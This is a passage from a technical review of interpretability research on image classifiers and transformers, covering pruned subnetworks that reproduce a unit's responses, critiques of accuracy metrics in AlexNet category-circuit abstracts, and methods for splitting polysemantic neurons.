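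In these diagrams, each node is a filter and each line is a kernel. The layers run from the image to the target filter, so each line connects a filter to one that takes its output as input. A red line is a kernel that mostly excites the filter it leads to, a blue line is one that mostly inhibits it, and a grey line is one that does a mixture of both. The width of a line shows the kernel's ActGrad score.

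The diagram continues back to the pixels, unlike the hand-drawn car circuit. It shows each first-layer filter as a small colour picture, with the weights of the filter's three kernels as the red, green and blue parts. An edge detector, for instance, might appear as a light stripe beside a dark one. Filters in later layers don't take colours as input, so their weights would make no sense as a colour picture. Hamblin and colleagues instead show these filters with feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a program adjusts step by step until they strongly activate the filter.

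One can read the diagram by following the widest lines backwards from conv3:56. A red line from a second-layer filter means that the pattern in that filter's picture tends to raise the target's response, and a blue line means that it tends to lower it. Effects combine along a route, so if a first-layer filter excites a second-layer filter that inhibits the target, more activity in the first-layer filter tends to lower the target's response. Two inhibitory kernels in a row tend to raise the target's response, but only while the filter between them is active, because a filter already switched off by its ReLU cannot be inhibited further.

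The colours summarise a kernel but do not show its layout. Each kernel is a small spatial template that specifies where an earlier pattern should appear. A kernel with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right responds positively to a pattern on the left and negatively to the same pattern on the right. It would appear as a grey line, which could be mistaken for a weak or confused connection even though its arrangement is specific. A reader therefore also has to look at the kernel's weights to see how the parts fit together.

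A subnetwork of 13 kernels has few enough routes to check them all by hand. For example, six kernels might give two first-layer filters their full colour input, four might connect those filters to three in the second layer, and three might connect those to the target. Someone can then predict what the unit should respond to, make an image to test the prediction and run the subnetwork on it. Doing the same with 210 kernels would be slow and error-prone.

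Hamblin and colleagues generate the feature visualisations in the pruned subnetwork, whereas Olah and colleagues used the full network. Using the subnetwork keeps the pictures consistent with the kernels in the diagram. In the full network, an image might excite a filter through kernels that the diagram leaves out, so the diagram would not explain the response. Generating the pictures both ways would further test whether the subnetwork preserves the filter's response. The program that makes them searches for inputs with extreme responses, so it may find images on which the two networks disagree even if their responses to ordinary photographs are highly correlated.

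The line widths show scores from the intact network, where a kernel with a middling score may still account for most of the response once 99.9% of the kernels are removed. Rescoring the 13 remaining kernels within the subnetwork would take little time and would show how much each one contributes to its response.

Hamblin and colleagues chose conv3:56 because their tests showed that its response survives heavy pruning. It shows how simple a subnetwork can become, but a diagram for a more typical unit would need more kernels, possibly enough to be as hard to read as the 210-kernel version.

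### Similar tests on transformers

The main experiment used AlexNet, from 2012, and other convolutional classifiers from the few years after it. Transformers are now common for both images and text, but no later study appears to have repeated the full experiment on one. That would require choosing one hidden unit, pruning the network between it and the input, and measuring the unit's response at each subnetwork size.

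The closest is Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, which examines neurons in the MLP layers of small language models from the GPT-2 family and Qwen2.5. These neurons read from the residual stream, so before the activation function a neuron's value is a sum with one term for each earlier component:

z = Σₛ cₛ · (w · uₛ) / Z + b

Here cₛ is the activation of component s, uₛ is the direction in which it writes to the residual stream, w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is its bias, and Z is the factor by which the transformer rescales the stream. A component can be an earlier neuron or one dimension of an attention layer's output. Knittel and Pfister score each component by how much its term varies from token to token:

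score = (w · uₛ)² · Var(cₛ / Z)

The score uses the variance because components are removed by mean ablation, which changes nothing if a component's output is constant. It requires no training or gradients, and the variances, once computed, can be reused for every later neuron. But it is calculated for each component separately, so two components that cancel in the sum can both receive high scores.

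With only 5% of the earlier components left, fidelity was above 0.9 in most layers. Fidelity here is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a token on which the neuron was originally active ranks above one on which it was not, when tokens are ranked by the neuron's response after pruning. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like correlation, AUROC ignores the overall size of the response but detects a reversal. If the two largest of the original responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 count as active, the reversed responses 4, 3, 2 and 1 have an AUROC of 0.

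This result is encouraging, but Knittel and Pfister remove only inputs to the target neuron, and the components that remain still receive all of their own inputs. Tracing the neuron back to the text would require pruning those inputs as well, and the number of components needed could grow quickly. If 100 neurons each relied on an independently chosen 5% of an earlier layer, they would together need 99.4% of it. The total stays small only if the neurons rely on many of the same components.

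They also applied a separate mask to every neuron in all layers at once, so that errors could accumulate. At moderate levels of pruning, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next token, stayed close to the original model's. This shows that the individual approximations are good enough to work together. The test does not yield a small subnetwork for any one neuron, because the model still contains all its neurons and each has its own set of inputs.

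In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) pruned connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks in the vision transformer ViT-B and in OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. They paired each photograph with a copy in which a program had replaced the object with plausible background. They then replaced the signal along each connection in turn with the signal from the altered copy, and kept the replacement if the correct category's score fell only slightly relative to the scores of other categories.

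In ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the chosen category. This percentage is not comparable with the fraction of kernels kept, because a single connection between blocks carries the combined output of many neurons. The replaced connections also still supply information about the background, which in many photographs is a clue to the category. Accuracy is a more lenient measure than correlation or the normalised difference, because a category's score can fall a long way in the subnetwork without affecting accuracy, as long as it stays above the scores of the other categories.

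## Subnetworks for the category outputs of an image classifier

AlexNet's last layer has 1,000 units, one for each ImageNet category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit has the highest output. Three conference abstracts from Harvard extend Hamblin and colleagues' method to all of these units. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, May 2025) presented the first results. Andrade and Konkle gave the fullest account of the procedure in August 2025. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, May 2026) described a revised method. No full paper appears to have followed, and several details that affect the results remain unclear.

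### Putting the pruned unit back into the classifier

A category unit cannot classify a photograph alone, because the answer also depends on the other 999 outputs. The group therefore measures circuit substitution accuracy (CSA). They run the subnetwork, put its output for the chosen category in place of the original one, and leave the other 999 outputs as the full network computed them. They then take the share of correct detections and subtract the share of false alarms:

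CSA = H / N_target − F / N_other

H is the number of the N_target photographs of the target category that the network assigns to that category. F is the number of the N_other photographs of other things that the network assigns to the target category. The score subtracts F/N_other from H/N_target, so a unit that always had the highest output would get 1 − 1 = 0 rather than the perfect score it would get from H/N_target alone.

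Andrade and Konkle describe the two shares in words without stating the denominators, but this formula fits the 52.3% average they report for the unpruned network. If they had divided the false alarms by N_target instead, the average would be twice the network's accuracy minus 100%, because every misclassified photograph is a miss for one category and a false alarm for another. An average of 52.3% would then require an accuracy of 76%, far above AlexNet's.

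The formula penalizes false alarms very little. With 20 photographs from each category, one more correct detection adds 5 percentage points, while one more false alarm subtracts 0.005 percentage points. A unit that detects one more photograph of its category therefore scores higher unless it also produces at least 999 more false alarms.

### From scores to a category subnetwork

Andrade and Konkle score each connection by multiplying its activation by the gradient, as ActGrad does, and average the result over photographs from ImageNet's training set. They needed at least four photographs per category for a stable ranking.

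They choose each subnetwork's size using 20 photographs per category and test the subnetwork on 30 others. At each size, they refit the output unit's bias to maximize CSA. They prune the fully connected layers until CSA falls below a chosen threshold, then prune the convolutional layers. If the same threshold applies to both stages, the first stage may use up most of the permitted drop in CSA before the second begins.

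The sign of the scores could matter even more. ActGrad takes the absolute value of each product, whereas Andrade and Konkle describe their score as a linear estimate of the connection's contribution to the unit's activation and mention no absolute value. If they kept the sign, the most inhibitory connections have the lowest scores and are removed first. Suppose four connections contribute 4, 1, −0.1 and −3, for a response of 1.9. Removing the connection with the lowest signed score (−3) raises the response to 4.9, while removing the one with the smallest absolute score (−0.1) raises it only to 2.0.

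### Pruning excitation and inhibition separately

In their 2026 method, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez deal with this by pruning positive and negative connections separately to keep excitation and inhibition in balance. They call this sign-aware pruning. The simplest way would be to rank the connections of each sign by strength and keep the same share of both.

Taking absolute values would not always be enough. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that negative weights help to prevent mistakes such as a banana detector responding to a duck's bill. Suppose a banana unit is shown a photograph of each. Its four excitatory connections each contribute 3 on both photographs, and its four inhibitory connections each contribute −2 on the banana and −3 on the bill. The table shows what happens when half of the connections remain.

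| Connections kept | Response to banana | Response to duck's bill |
|---|---|---|
| all eight | 4 | 0 |
| the four with the highest absolute scores on the banana | 12 | 12 |
| two excitatory and two inhibitory | 2 | 0 |

The absolute ranking keeps only excitatory connections, and the unit no longer responds differently to the two photographs. Refitting the bias could not restore the difference. The balanced selection halves the response to the banana, but the unit still responds differently to the two photographs.

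The second change concerns how much to remove from each layer. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez allocate the pruning with a "marginal-loss metric", which they do not define. Such a rule usually estimates how much the next cut in each layer would raise the loss, then makes the cut that would raise it least. If removing another 1,000 connections would raise the loss by 0.02 in one layer and by 0.001 in another, the rule removes them from the second layer and compares the layers again. Pruning then moves between layers as these estimates change, without finishing one group of layers before starting on the next.

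With both changes, the subnetworks keep on average about 93% of the weights in the first layer. The share falls through the convolutional layers and is 5.2% in layer 6, the first fully connected layer.

### Why the three sets of results differ

The reported sizes and accuracies vary widely:

| Abstract | Connections kept | Accuracy compared with the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, smallest size reaching 85% | 5.0% (median) | 85% |
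| May 2025, best size | 13.3% (median) | 188% (median) |
| August 2025 | 45.3% or 54.7% (mean) | 90.9% (47.5% against 52.3%) |
| May 2026 | 6% | 2% higher |

The August abstract gives an average "sparsity" of 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. As Hamblin and colleagues use the term, 45.3% of the connections would remain. But Andrade and Konkle describe pruning over "increasing circuit sparsities", which suggests that 45.3% is the share removed. In either case, about half of the network remains, roughly ten times as much as in the smallest subnetworks of May 2025.

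Part of this gap may come from how the group calculated its percentages. AlexNet's first two fully connected layers have 54.5 million parameters, according to *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), while its five convolutional layers have about 2.5 million weights. If 45.3% of all the weights remain, the fully connected layers must have kept at least 43% of theirs, even if the convolutional layers lost nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the 5.2% in layer 6 a year later. But if Andrade and Konkle averaged the percentages over layers, much of the disagreement could disappear. A subnetwork that keeps 70% of the weights in each convolutional layer and 5% in each of the two large layers averages 51% across layers but keeps only 8% of all the weights.

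For the same reason, a figure such as 5% or 6% mostly reflects the fully connected layers, which have many more connections than they need. In the work on dendritic networks, AlexNet with only 1.29 million parameters left in those two layers still classified 53.3% of photographs correctly after retraining. Retraining makes it much easier to preserve accuracy than pruning alone does. Still, if so few connections are enough for all 1,000 categories, the fact that one category needs few of them is weak evidence that it has a dedicated route.

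The targets in the abstracts also differ. Dropping to 85% of the baseline permits more pruning than stopping at about 91%. But the 2026 subnetworks are small even with no loss of accuracy, so the target cannot fully explain the improvement. Sign-aware pruning and the new allocation between layers are the obvious other candidates, but Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez do not report the effect of each separately.

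The 188% figure uses the best subnetwork size for each category. Picking the best of many sizes tends to favour lucky results, especially with few photographs. Andrade and Konkle guard against this by using 30 separate test photographs per category, but Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle do not mention a separate test set. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain a near doubling.

### When pruning improves the unit

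A perfect copy of a unit would score exactly 100% of the baseline, so a subnetwork that scores 188% has failed to preserve the unit, even if the change might be useful. Suppose the full network recognises 10 of 20 photographs of a category, and the substituted unit, at 188% of the baseline, recognises about 19. The other 999 outputs have not changed, so the unit's own output must have risen on each of the nine extra photographs. Each rise is an error in the pruning problem that Hamblin and colleagues set out to solve. Such a subnetwork also can't explain why the full network misses those nine photographs, because it recognises them.

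Matching the baseline also doesn't prove that a subnetwork preserves the original outputs. It can misclassify five photographs that the full network recognised and recognise five that the full network missed. The 2% improvement reported in 2026 could therefore come from close copies of the full network or from larger changes that nearly cancel out. Correlation with the original outputs or Zhang's measure of agreement with the full network's decisions would help to separate these cases, but none of the three abstracts reports either.

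Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suggest that the improvement occurs because the full network must use inhibition to manage interference between competing pathways. A network that sorts images into 1,000 categories through shared layers will send some signals to the wrong units, and inhibition may suppress those units' responses. Once pruning has removed the competing pathways, a category unit could respond more clearly.

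Independent work gives some support for this. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues trained small networks with too few hidden neurons to represent every feature separately. Inputs unrelated to a given output both excited and inhibited it, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the photographs that most strongly excited and inhibited one unit at the same time tended to do the same to many others, as one would expect from interference. Removing both effects would barely change the unit's response. In *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that removing a unit's positive inputs disrupted the object in its feature visualisation, while removing its negative inputs mainly altered the background texture. A unit that loses inhibition might therefore respond to its object in surroundings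 that previously suppressed the response.

A less interesting explanation is that the unit's output increased overall. Suppose the full network makes 10 correct detections out of 20 for a category and 10 false alarms among the other 19,980 photographs, for a CSA of almost 50%. Raising the unit's bias might give 19 correct detections and 400 false alarms. CSA would then be 95% − 2% = 93%, or 186% of the baseline, even though no connections had been removed and most of the unit's detections would be false. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle do not mention a fitted bias, but removing inhibitory connections first would raise the output in much the same way.

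The size of the gain also suggests that CSA overlooks false alarms. Half of the categories reached at least 188% of their baseline CSA, and because CSA cannot exceed 100%, their baselines must have been 53% or less. If the baselines in May were similar to the August average of 52.3%, many of the pruned units must have scored close to 100%, which is hard to believe of AlexNet if CSA counts false alarms.

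Refitting the unpruned unit's bias in the same way would give a fairer baseline. Another test would be to replace all 1,000 outputs with their pruned versions at once. The combined classifier should be far more accurate than AlexNet if each unit had become better at recognising its category. If pruning had only made the outputs larger, most of the gain should vanish, because the outputs for the other categories would be larger too.

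Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, saw a similar rise in ResNet-101, a much deeper image classifier. They kept the channels that mattered most to one category and set the others to zero. Accuracy on photographs of that category peaked at 86% with 70% of the channels left, compared with 81% for the full network. When they kept only channels that their algorithm chose consistently across random subsets of the photographs, the peak rose to 96%. They attribute the lower accuracy of larger subnetworks to competing or spurious features. But these figures cover only photographs of the target category, so a network that always answered with that category would score 100%. Accuracy on other categories fell, which Anani and colleagues take as a sign that the subnetworks are specific to their category, but a bias towards the target category would have the same effect.

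### How many connections categories share

The Harvard group studies human vision and uses AlexNet as a stand-in for the brain, whose connections nobody can map completely. Every connection should contribute to every category if recognition is fully distributed, while each category should have its own connections if recognition is highly specialised. Andrade and Konkle compare two subnetworks by their Jaccard similarity, the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Most pairs of categories had very similar subnetworks, though some were quite distinct. The May 2025 abstract gives similarities ranging from less than 1% to more than 99%.

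Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez found that sharing declines from layer to layer. Some decline would occur even if connections were chosen at random, because the later layers keep fewer of them. Two random selections have an expected similarity of about 87% if each keeps 93% of a layer's connections, but only about 3% if each keeps 5.2%.

Layer 6 nevertheless shows a pattern that random selection would not produce. Each subnetwork keeps 5.2% of the layer's connections on average, so the average connection belongs to 52 of the 1,000 subnetworks. Random selection would give a median of about 52 as well, but the actual median is three. A small share of the connections must therefore belong to a great many subnetworks, while most belong to very few. The network may have a common core with specialised branches, but a few neurons that are active on almost every photograph could also give their connections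 high scores for many categories.

Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez also combined the subnetworks for animate categories and compared them with those for inanimate ones. The two groups' subnetworks diverged through the early convolutional layers, and in the later fully connected layers many connections served one group almost exclusively. But connections that serve few categories will often serve only one group by chance. If 40% of the categories are animate, 28% of the connections that each serve three randomly chosen categories would serve only one group. The division between animate and inanimate is convincing only to the extent that it exceeds this chance level, which the abstract does not give.

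## Extracting a separate subnetwork for each kind of input

The Harvard abstracts compare subnetworks for different units. Hamblin and colleagues had earlier compared subnetworks for a single unit, extracting one for each kind of image that excites it. They call these subnetworks "subcircuits".

Narrowing the target input set never raises the number of connections needed to reproduce the unit's responses, and may lower it. A subnetwork that reproduces the responses to a broad set of photographs also reproduces them for any part of that set, but a smaller subnetwork may be enough for that part alone. Suppose a unit computes f = h₁ + h₂ + h₃. On photographs of dogs the three activations are 8, 0 and 2, and on photographs of metal objects they are 0, 8 and 2, so the response is 10 in both cases. Preserving both responses takes all three connections, but preserving the response to dogs takes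 only those from h₁ and h₃. ActGrad gives h₂ a score of zero on the dog photographs, so its connection is removed first.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more apparently unrelated kinds of input. Hamblin and colleagues wanted to know why such units exist. The unit may detect a feature that the images share, such as a striped texture, but that people overlook because the objects are so different. Or training may have packed two separate computations into one unit to save space, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

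Running a subnetwork on images it was not extracted for can help decide between these explanations. In the example, the dog subnetwork responds to metal objects with 2 instead of 10, because it lacks h₂. If the unit instead computed 5s, where s is 2 whenever the image contains stripes, the responses to dogs and metal objects would both depend on the same single connection. The dog subnetwork would then respond to metal objects with 10.

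### Terrier faces and metal cylinders

Hamblin and colleagues searched the convolutional filters of their sparsity-regularised AlexNet for candidates. For each filter, they collected the 300 strongest activations on ImageNet's training photographs, at most one per photograph, and cropped the image patch that produced each one. They then recorded how all the filters in the same layer responded to each patch, which gave one list of activations per patch, or 300 for each filter searched. If these lists fall into distinct groups, the layer as a whole separates the patches into different kinds, although the filter responds strongly to all of them.

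They looked for groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves scattered points out. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, so it can find none for a filter. With a minimum of ten patches per cluster, it rarely found more than two. Filter conv5:9, in the fifth convolutional layer, had two clusters, one of patches that look like terrier faces and one of patches that look like metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

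Hamblin and colleagues scored the kernels separately on each group, starting the gradient from the highest activation in each map. They then extracted subnetworks for each group at 70 evenly spaced sizes, from 50% of the kernels down to 0.5%. They measured fidelity by the normalised difference.

Each subnetwork preserved the responses to its own group even after heavy pruning, but its responses to the other group diverged from the original ones after much less pruning. This would be expected if the filter mostly uses different kernels for terriers and cylinders, and it is evidence against a single shared feature. However, the normalised difference does not show whether the responses to the other group fell or rose. Pruning can remove inhibition as well as excitation, so a terrier subnetwork could in principle respond too strongly to cylinders.

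To find where the two subnetworks differ, Hamblin and colleagues took the smallest subnetwork for each group that kept its normalised difference below 0.15, then measured the overlap in each layer by Jaccard similarity. The two subnetworks used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, where filters detect edges and simple contrasts, but differed more in the later layers.

The overlap in the first layer is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it appears, because subnetworks from this AlexNet tend to keep almost all of that layer. As with the category subnetworks, overlap would decline somewhat from layer to layer even if the choice of kernels were unrelated to terriers or cylinders.

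As a control, Hamblin and colleagues pooled the patches, divided them at random into two groups that each contained terriers and cylinders, and repeated the extraction. Each subnetwork preserved the responses to both groups, and the two subnetworks overlapped heavily in every layer. The low overlap between the terrier and cylinder subnetworks must therefore come from a difference between the two kinds of image.

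The control rules out scores so unstable that any two sets of patches would give different subnetworks. The main pruning experiment also had a weakness, which is that it chose and tested subnetworks on the same photographs. The control partly addresses this because a subnetwork chosen on half of the patches also worked on the other half.

But random mixing evens out every difference between the groups, so we cannot tell from the control which difference matters. Terriers and cylinders are different kinds of object, but they also differ in colour, texture and outline. Splitting the terriers into left-facing and right-facing ones might also produce two separable subnetworks. The search also made some separation likely, because it selected patches that the fifth layer represents differently. Those differences come from earlier layers, and a kernel that is inactive on one group gets a low score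 for that group whatever the unit detects.

Hamblin and colleagues repeated the analysis on conv5:161, a filter that responds to monkey faces and to written text, and again obtained separate subnetworks. The result therefore holds for more than one filter, but it doesn't show how common such units are, because a search picked out both filters for having clearly distinct groups.

### A circle detector that also splits

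The filter conv4:53 in AlexNet appears to detect concentric circles, judging by its feature visualisation and the photographs that activate it most. Few people would call it polysemantic. Hamblin and colleagues used it to ask whether a shape detector is made of separable detectors for simpler parts.

They drew quarter-circle arcs, varying the radius and the arc's direction from the circle's centre. They placed each arc in the part of the image that feeds the central position of the filter's map and recorded the activation there. The filter responded positively to most arcs, with regular peaks and troughs as the rotation and size changed.

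They then chose one arc at a peak and extracted a subnetwork for that image alone. When they ran it on all the arcs, it still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A subnetwork extracted for an arc at a different rotation behaved the same way for its own rotation. The two subnetworks shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

Convolution may explain why size and rotation have different effects. A larger arc at the same rotation has edges at roughly the same angles as a smaller one, but further from the centre. Since a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, kernels that detect the small arc's edges can also detect the large arc's edges. A rotated arc has edges at different angles, so detecting them may require different kernels.

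The second set of images contained right-angled corners in place of arcs. The filter's activation was negative for corners of every size and rotation, even though a corner touches the matching arc at both ends and runs in the same direction there. Hamblin and colleagues had predicted that corners would inhibit the filter, reasoning that otherwise it would respond to squares as well as circles.

They then extracted subnetworks for individual corners. Each preserved the inhibition when the corner changed size or was turned by 90 degrees, and two subnetworks for corners at different angles again had an overlap below 0.1. The explanation is similar to the one for arcs. If a corner consists of a horizontal and a vertical line, turning it by 90 degrees gives another horizontal and vertical line, with one of them shifted. The paper's main text gives the rotation as 45 degrees and its appendix gives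 90, but only 90 fits this explanation, since a 45-degree turn would make both lines diagonal.

The corner experiment also suggests a way to find the inhibitory kernels that scoring by the highest activation can miss. When the chosen images inhibit the unit and the extraction preserves its negative activation, those kernels rank at the top.

### Separate routes and unrelated meanings

Separable subnetworks are not enough to make a unit polysemantic. If they were, the circle detector would be polysemantic, with a different meaning for arcs at each rotation. Its subnetworks overlap no more than those for terriers and cylinders, which still shared most of the first layer. This comparison is rough because the arc subnetworks came from single images and may have been smaller. Separability shows that a unit combines signals from different routes and that different inputs rely on different routes,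 but not whether those inputs have anything in common.

One difference between the two filters is that a complete circle contains all of the arcs, whereas a terrier and a metal cylinder rarely appear in the same patch, and either object alone can produce one of its filter's 300 strongest activations. Comparing conv4:53's responses to a single arc and a complete circle would show how much it depends on several parts appearing together.

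Even that test would not settle whether a unit is polysemantic. One InceptionV1 neuron combines the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Either kind of head can excite the neuron by itself, and input-specific subnetworks would probably separate the two pathways. Yet the neuron has an obvious single meaning, a dog's head facing in either direction. Calling conv5:9 polysemantic also requires judging that terriers and metal cylinders are unrelated, which can't be determined by pruning.

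The opposite result would have been more informative. If the terrier subnetwork had reproduced the response to cylinders even at its smallest sizes, that would have been good evidence of a shared feature, and a researcher could have studied the remaining kernels to identify it. It would not have been proof, because a single kernel can carry two kinds of information.

### Grouping images by the connections they use

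Hamblin and colleagues group images by how a layer responds to them and then ask whether the groups use different connections. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, so it instead groups images by the connections they use.

For each neuron, they take the 100 images that excite it most. They multiply the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by the gradient of the chosen neuron with respect to it:

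Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂A_k / ∂Aᵢ

Here A_k is the activation of the chosen neuron and Aᵢ is that of neuron i in the previous layer. This is the product that ActGrad uses, with its sign kept. Each image has a list of contributions, and k-means clustering divides these lists into two groups. The centre of each group defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image is assigned to the group whose centre is closest to its list.

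The method needs only one step back through the network, so it takes much less computation than extracting subnetworks at 70 sizes. But because it removes nothing, Dreyer and colleagues never test whether the connections associated with one group can produce the response without the others.

They applied the method to the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers and judged the groups with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns each image patch into a list of numbers, which should be similar for patches that look alike. Grouping by contributions separated the patches better than grouping by the layer's activations, and almost as well as grouping with DINOv2, another large image model. For example, the patches for one ResNet-50 neuron split into lipstick and boars, and those for another split into printed letters and orcas. A few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons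 gained a lot from being divided, and most of the others already seemed to have one meaning.

Contributions work better than activations because activations also reflect things in the photograph that the neuron doesn't respond to. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. Photographs that also contain boats or aeroplanes produce quite different activations, but the connections that drive this neuron are much the same.

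Some neurons revealed problems with both the method and its evaluation. When set to find two groups, the method splits every neuron in two, even if the neuron has one meaning or three. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, so the neuron looks polysemantic by CLIP's standard. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different to people or images that the model treats differently. The same problem could arise with a terrier and a metal cylinder. The test on conv5:9 is useful because it does not rely on how similar the objects look.

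Several later methods build explicit structure from such groups. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides a neuron's top image patches into groups and draws a separate connection for each group from an earlier neuron to that one. The earlier neuron can then have a large positive weight for one group and a small or negative weight for another, where an ordinary circuit diagram would show a single line. However, *NeurFlow* groups the patches by the previous layer's average activations, and activations were the weaker basis for grouping in Dreyer and colleagues' comparison.

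*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) splits one channel into several, each meant to respond to only one concept. According to *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), this method needs labelled images and leaves a residual channel with no clear meaning. The *DUNE* method clusters the contributions from the previous layer without labels, using HDBSCAN, so the number of groups is not fixed in advance. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among new subunits, one for each group.

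Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 4, 4 and 2. The first connection contributes mainly when the input is a dog, the second mainly when it is a violin, and the third equally for both. The dog subunit gets weights of 4, 0 and 1, and the violin subunit gets 0, 4 and 1. Adding the subunits gives back the original weights, so the network's output cannot change. This avoids the errors that pruning introduces, but it does not show that the division is correct, because weights of 1, 3 and 2 for one subunit and 3, 1 and 0 for the other would also add up to the original weights.

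Bağcı and colleagues provide better evidence by using the subunits. In DINOv2, they used the model's own representation to measure how similar the images that most activate each unit are to one another. The average score rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features. The best one reached 56.9 and lowered the model's classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%. In an image-captioning model, they suppressed the subunits most responsible for a chosen object, such as a cake. This removed the object from the captions and preserved more of the other content than suppressing whole neurons or the autoencoders' features did.

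Bağcı and colleagues, like Dreyer and colleagues, look back only one layer when they divide a neuron. The neurons that feed a subunit may themselves be polysemantic, and dividing the subunit's weights doesn't change that. Cao and colleagues start from a category output and trace connections back through several layers, finding the neurons that most influence each neuron already in their diagram. Hamblin and colleagues' subnetworks extend back to the image, so they could see that the routes for terriers and cylinders start from mostly the same kernels.

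### Starting from a few pictures of a concept

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) start with a few images of a concept, rather than a chosen unit, and look for the neurons in successive layers that process it. For every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, they multiply the earlier neuron's activation by its effect on the later one and average the result over the images. They then choose a fixed number of neurons in each layer and sweep back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons to make the links between the chosen neurons in neighbouring layers as strong as possible.

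With 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, the method recovered every neuron in the InceptionV1 car circuit that Olah and colleagues had drawn by hand. It also found other neurons that respond to cars. The agreement between the two methods is a useful check on both, but it covers only one circuit, which Olah and colleagues had chosen because it was easy to interpret.

To run a test with a known answer, Rajaram and colleagues created CatFish, a dataset in which every picture combines objects from two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such pairs, made from ten kinds of object. For each object, they then used 25 images to find its neurons and blocked the signal between the first two layers of that circuit, leaving signals to all other neurons unchanged.

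Blocking a circuit sharply reduced accuracy on the pairs that included its object. Accuracy on the other pairs rose slightly, because the network less often misclassified them as pairs with the blocked object. Blocking the same number of neurons, chosen at random or for having the largest weights, had almost no effect. When shown a sports car with a loafer, the network without its sports-car circuit gave roughly equal probability to every pair that included a loafer, apparently because it could still recognize the loafer but not the car. The circuits for whole pairs also overlapped heavily with the combined circuits for their two objects.

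This approach, like Gao and colleagues' reversed pruning, tests whether the network needs the circuit, while Hamblin and colleagues' experiment tests whether a subnetwork is enough to produce a response. The first kind of test would strengthen the case for two separate computations in conv5:9 if deleting only the kernels that belong to the terrier subnetwork, and not to the cylinder subnetwork, abolished the response to terriers but left the response to cylinders intact.

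Rajaram and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, which written words can mislead. Given a photograph of a red traffic light labeled with the words "green traffic light", CLIP tended to answer "green". They used 50 example images to find the neurons that process the text, then removed those neurons. Accuracy on the misleading images rose from 3% to 87%, and the best version removed only 6% of the connections in one layer. The main limitation they acknowledge is that the method takes a preset number of neurons from each layer, even if a concept needs many in one layer and few in the next. Kwon and colleagues, who cite this work, later avoided a preset number by keeping the neurons whose scores pass a test.

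### Checking the path of an altered image

Hamblin and colleagues also use feature visualisations to support the division of conv5:9. The synthetic images that most excite the terrier subnetwork look clearly different from those that most excite the cylinder subnetwork. But a synthetic image may excite a unit through a different route than photographs do, in which case its appearance reveals little about how the unit responds to photographs.

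*Feature Accentuation* presents a way to make more natural images. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), the researchers start from a photograph x₀ instead of random noise and gradually change it to make the unit respond more strongly. They look for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ ‖ F_l(x) − F_l(x₀) ‖

The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the distance between the activations that the first l layers produce for the altered image and for the original. Each step applies the same random crops and noise to both images. The resulting image exaggerates whatever in the photograph excites the unit, and a mask can then limit the visible changes to the parts that affect its response.

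The researchers checked whether the network processes these images naturally by correlating their activations in each layer with those from ordinary photographs of the same category. Conventional feature visualisations had low correlations in most layers. The altered photographs correlated more strongly with ordinary photographs than ordinary photographs did with one another. One likely reason is that strengthening a category's features makes an image more typical of that category, and a typical image resembles the others more than they resemble each other.

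A moderate penalty worked best. With no penalty, the altered images became more like conventional feature visualisations. With a very strong one, they matched ordinary photographs well in the early layers but less well in the later ones.

This checks the layer as a whole, not the connections that lead to one unit. Two images can have highly correlated activations in a layer and still differ in the few neurons that drive the unit. An input-specific subnetwork would test these connections more directly. One could alter a terrier photograph to excite conv5:9 more strongly, then run it through the terrier and cylinder subnetworks. If only the terrier subnetwork reproduced the increase, the altered image would be exciting the unit through the same connections as the original.

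The researchers also tested whether the altered photographs help people predict what a unit will respond to. Participants saw two similar images and had to pick the one that strongly excited the unit, so guessing would give 50%. They scored 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% after seeing the photographs that excite the unit most, and 58.4% after seeing an altered photograph. The paper reports a statistically significant benefit, but the standard errors are about five percentage points, so the advantage over ordinary photographs is far from certain.

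## Whether the subnetwork works the way the full network does

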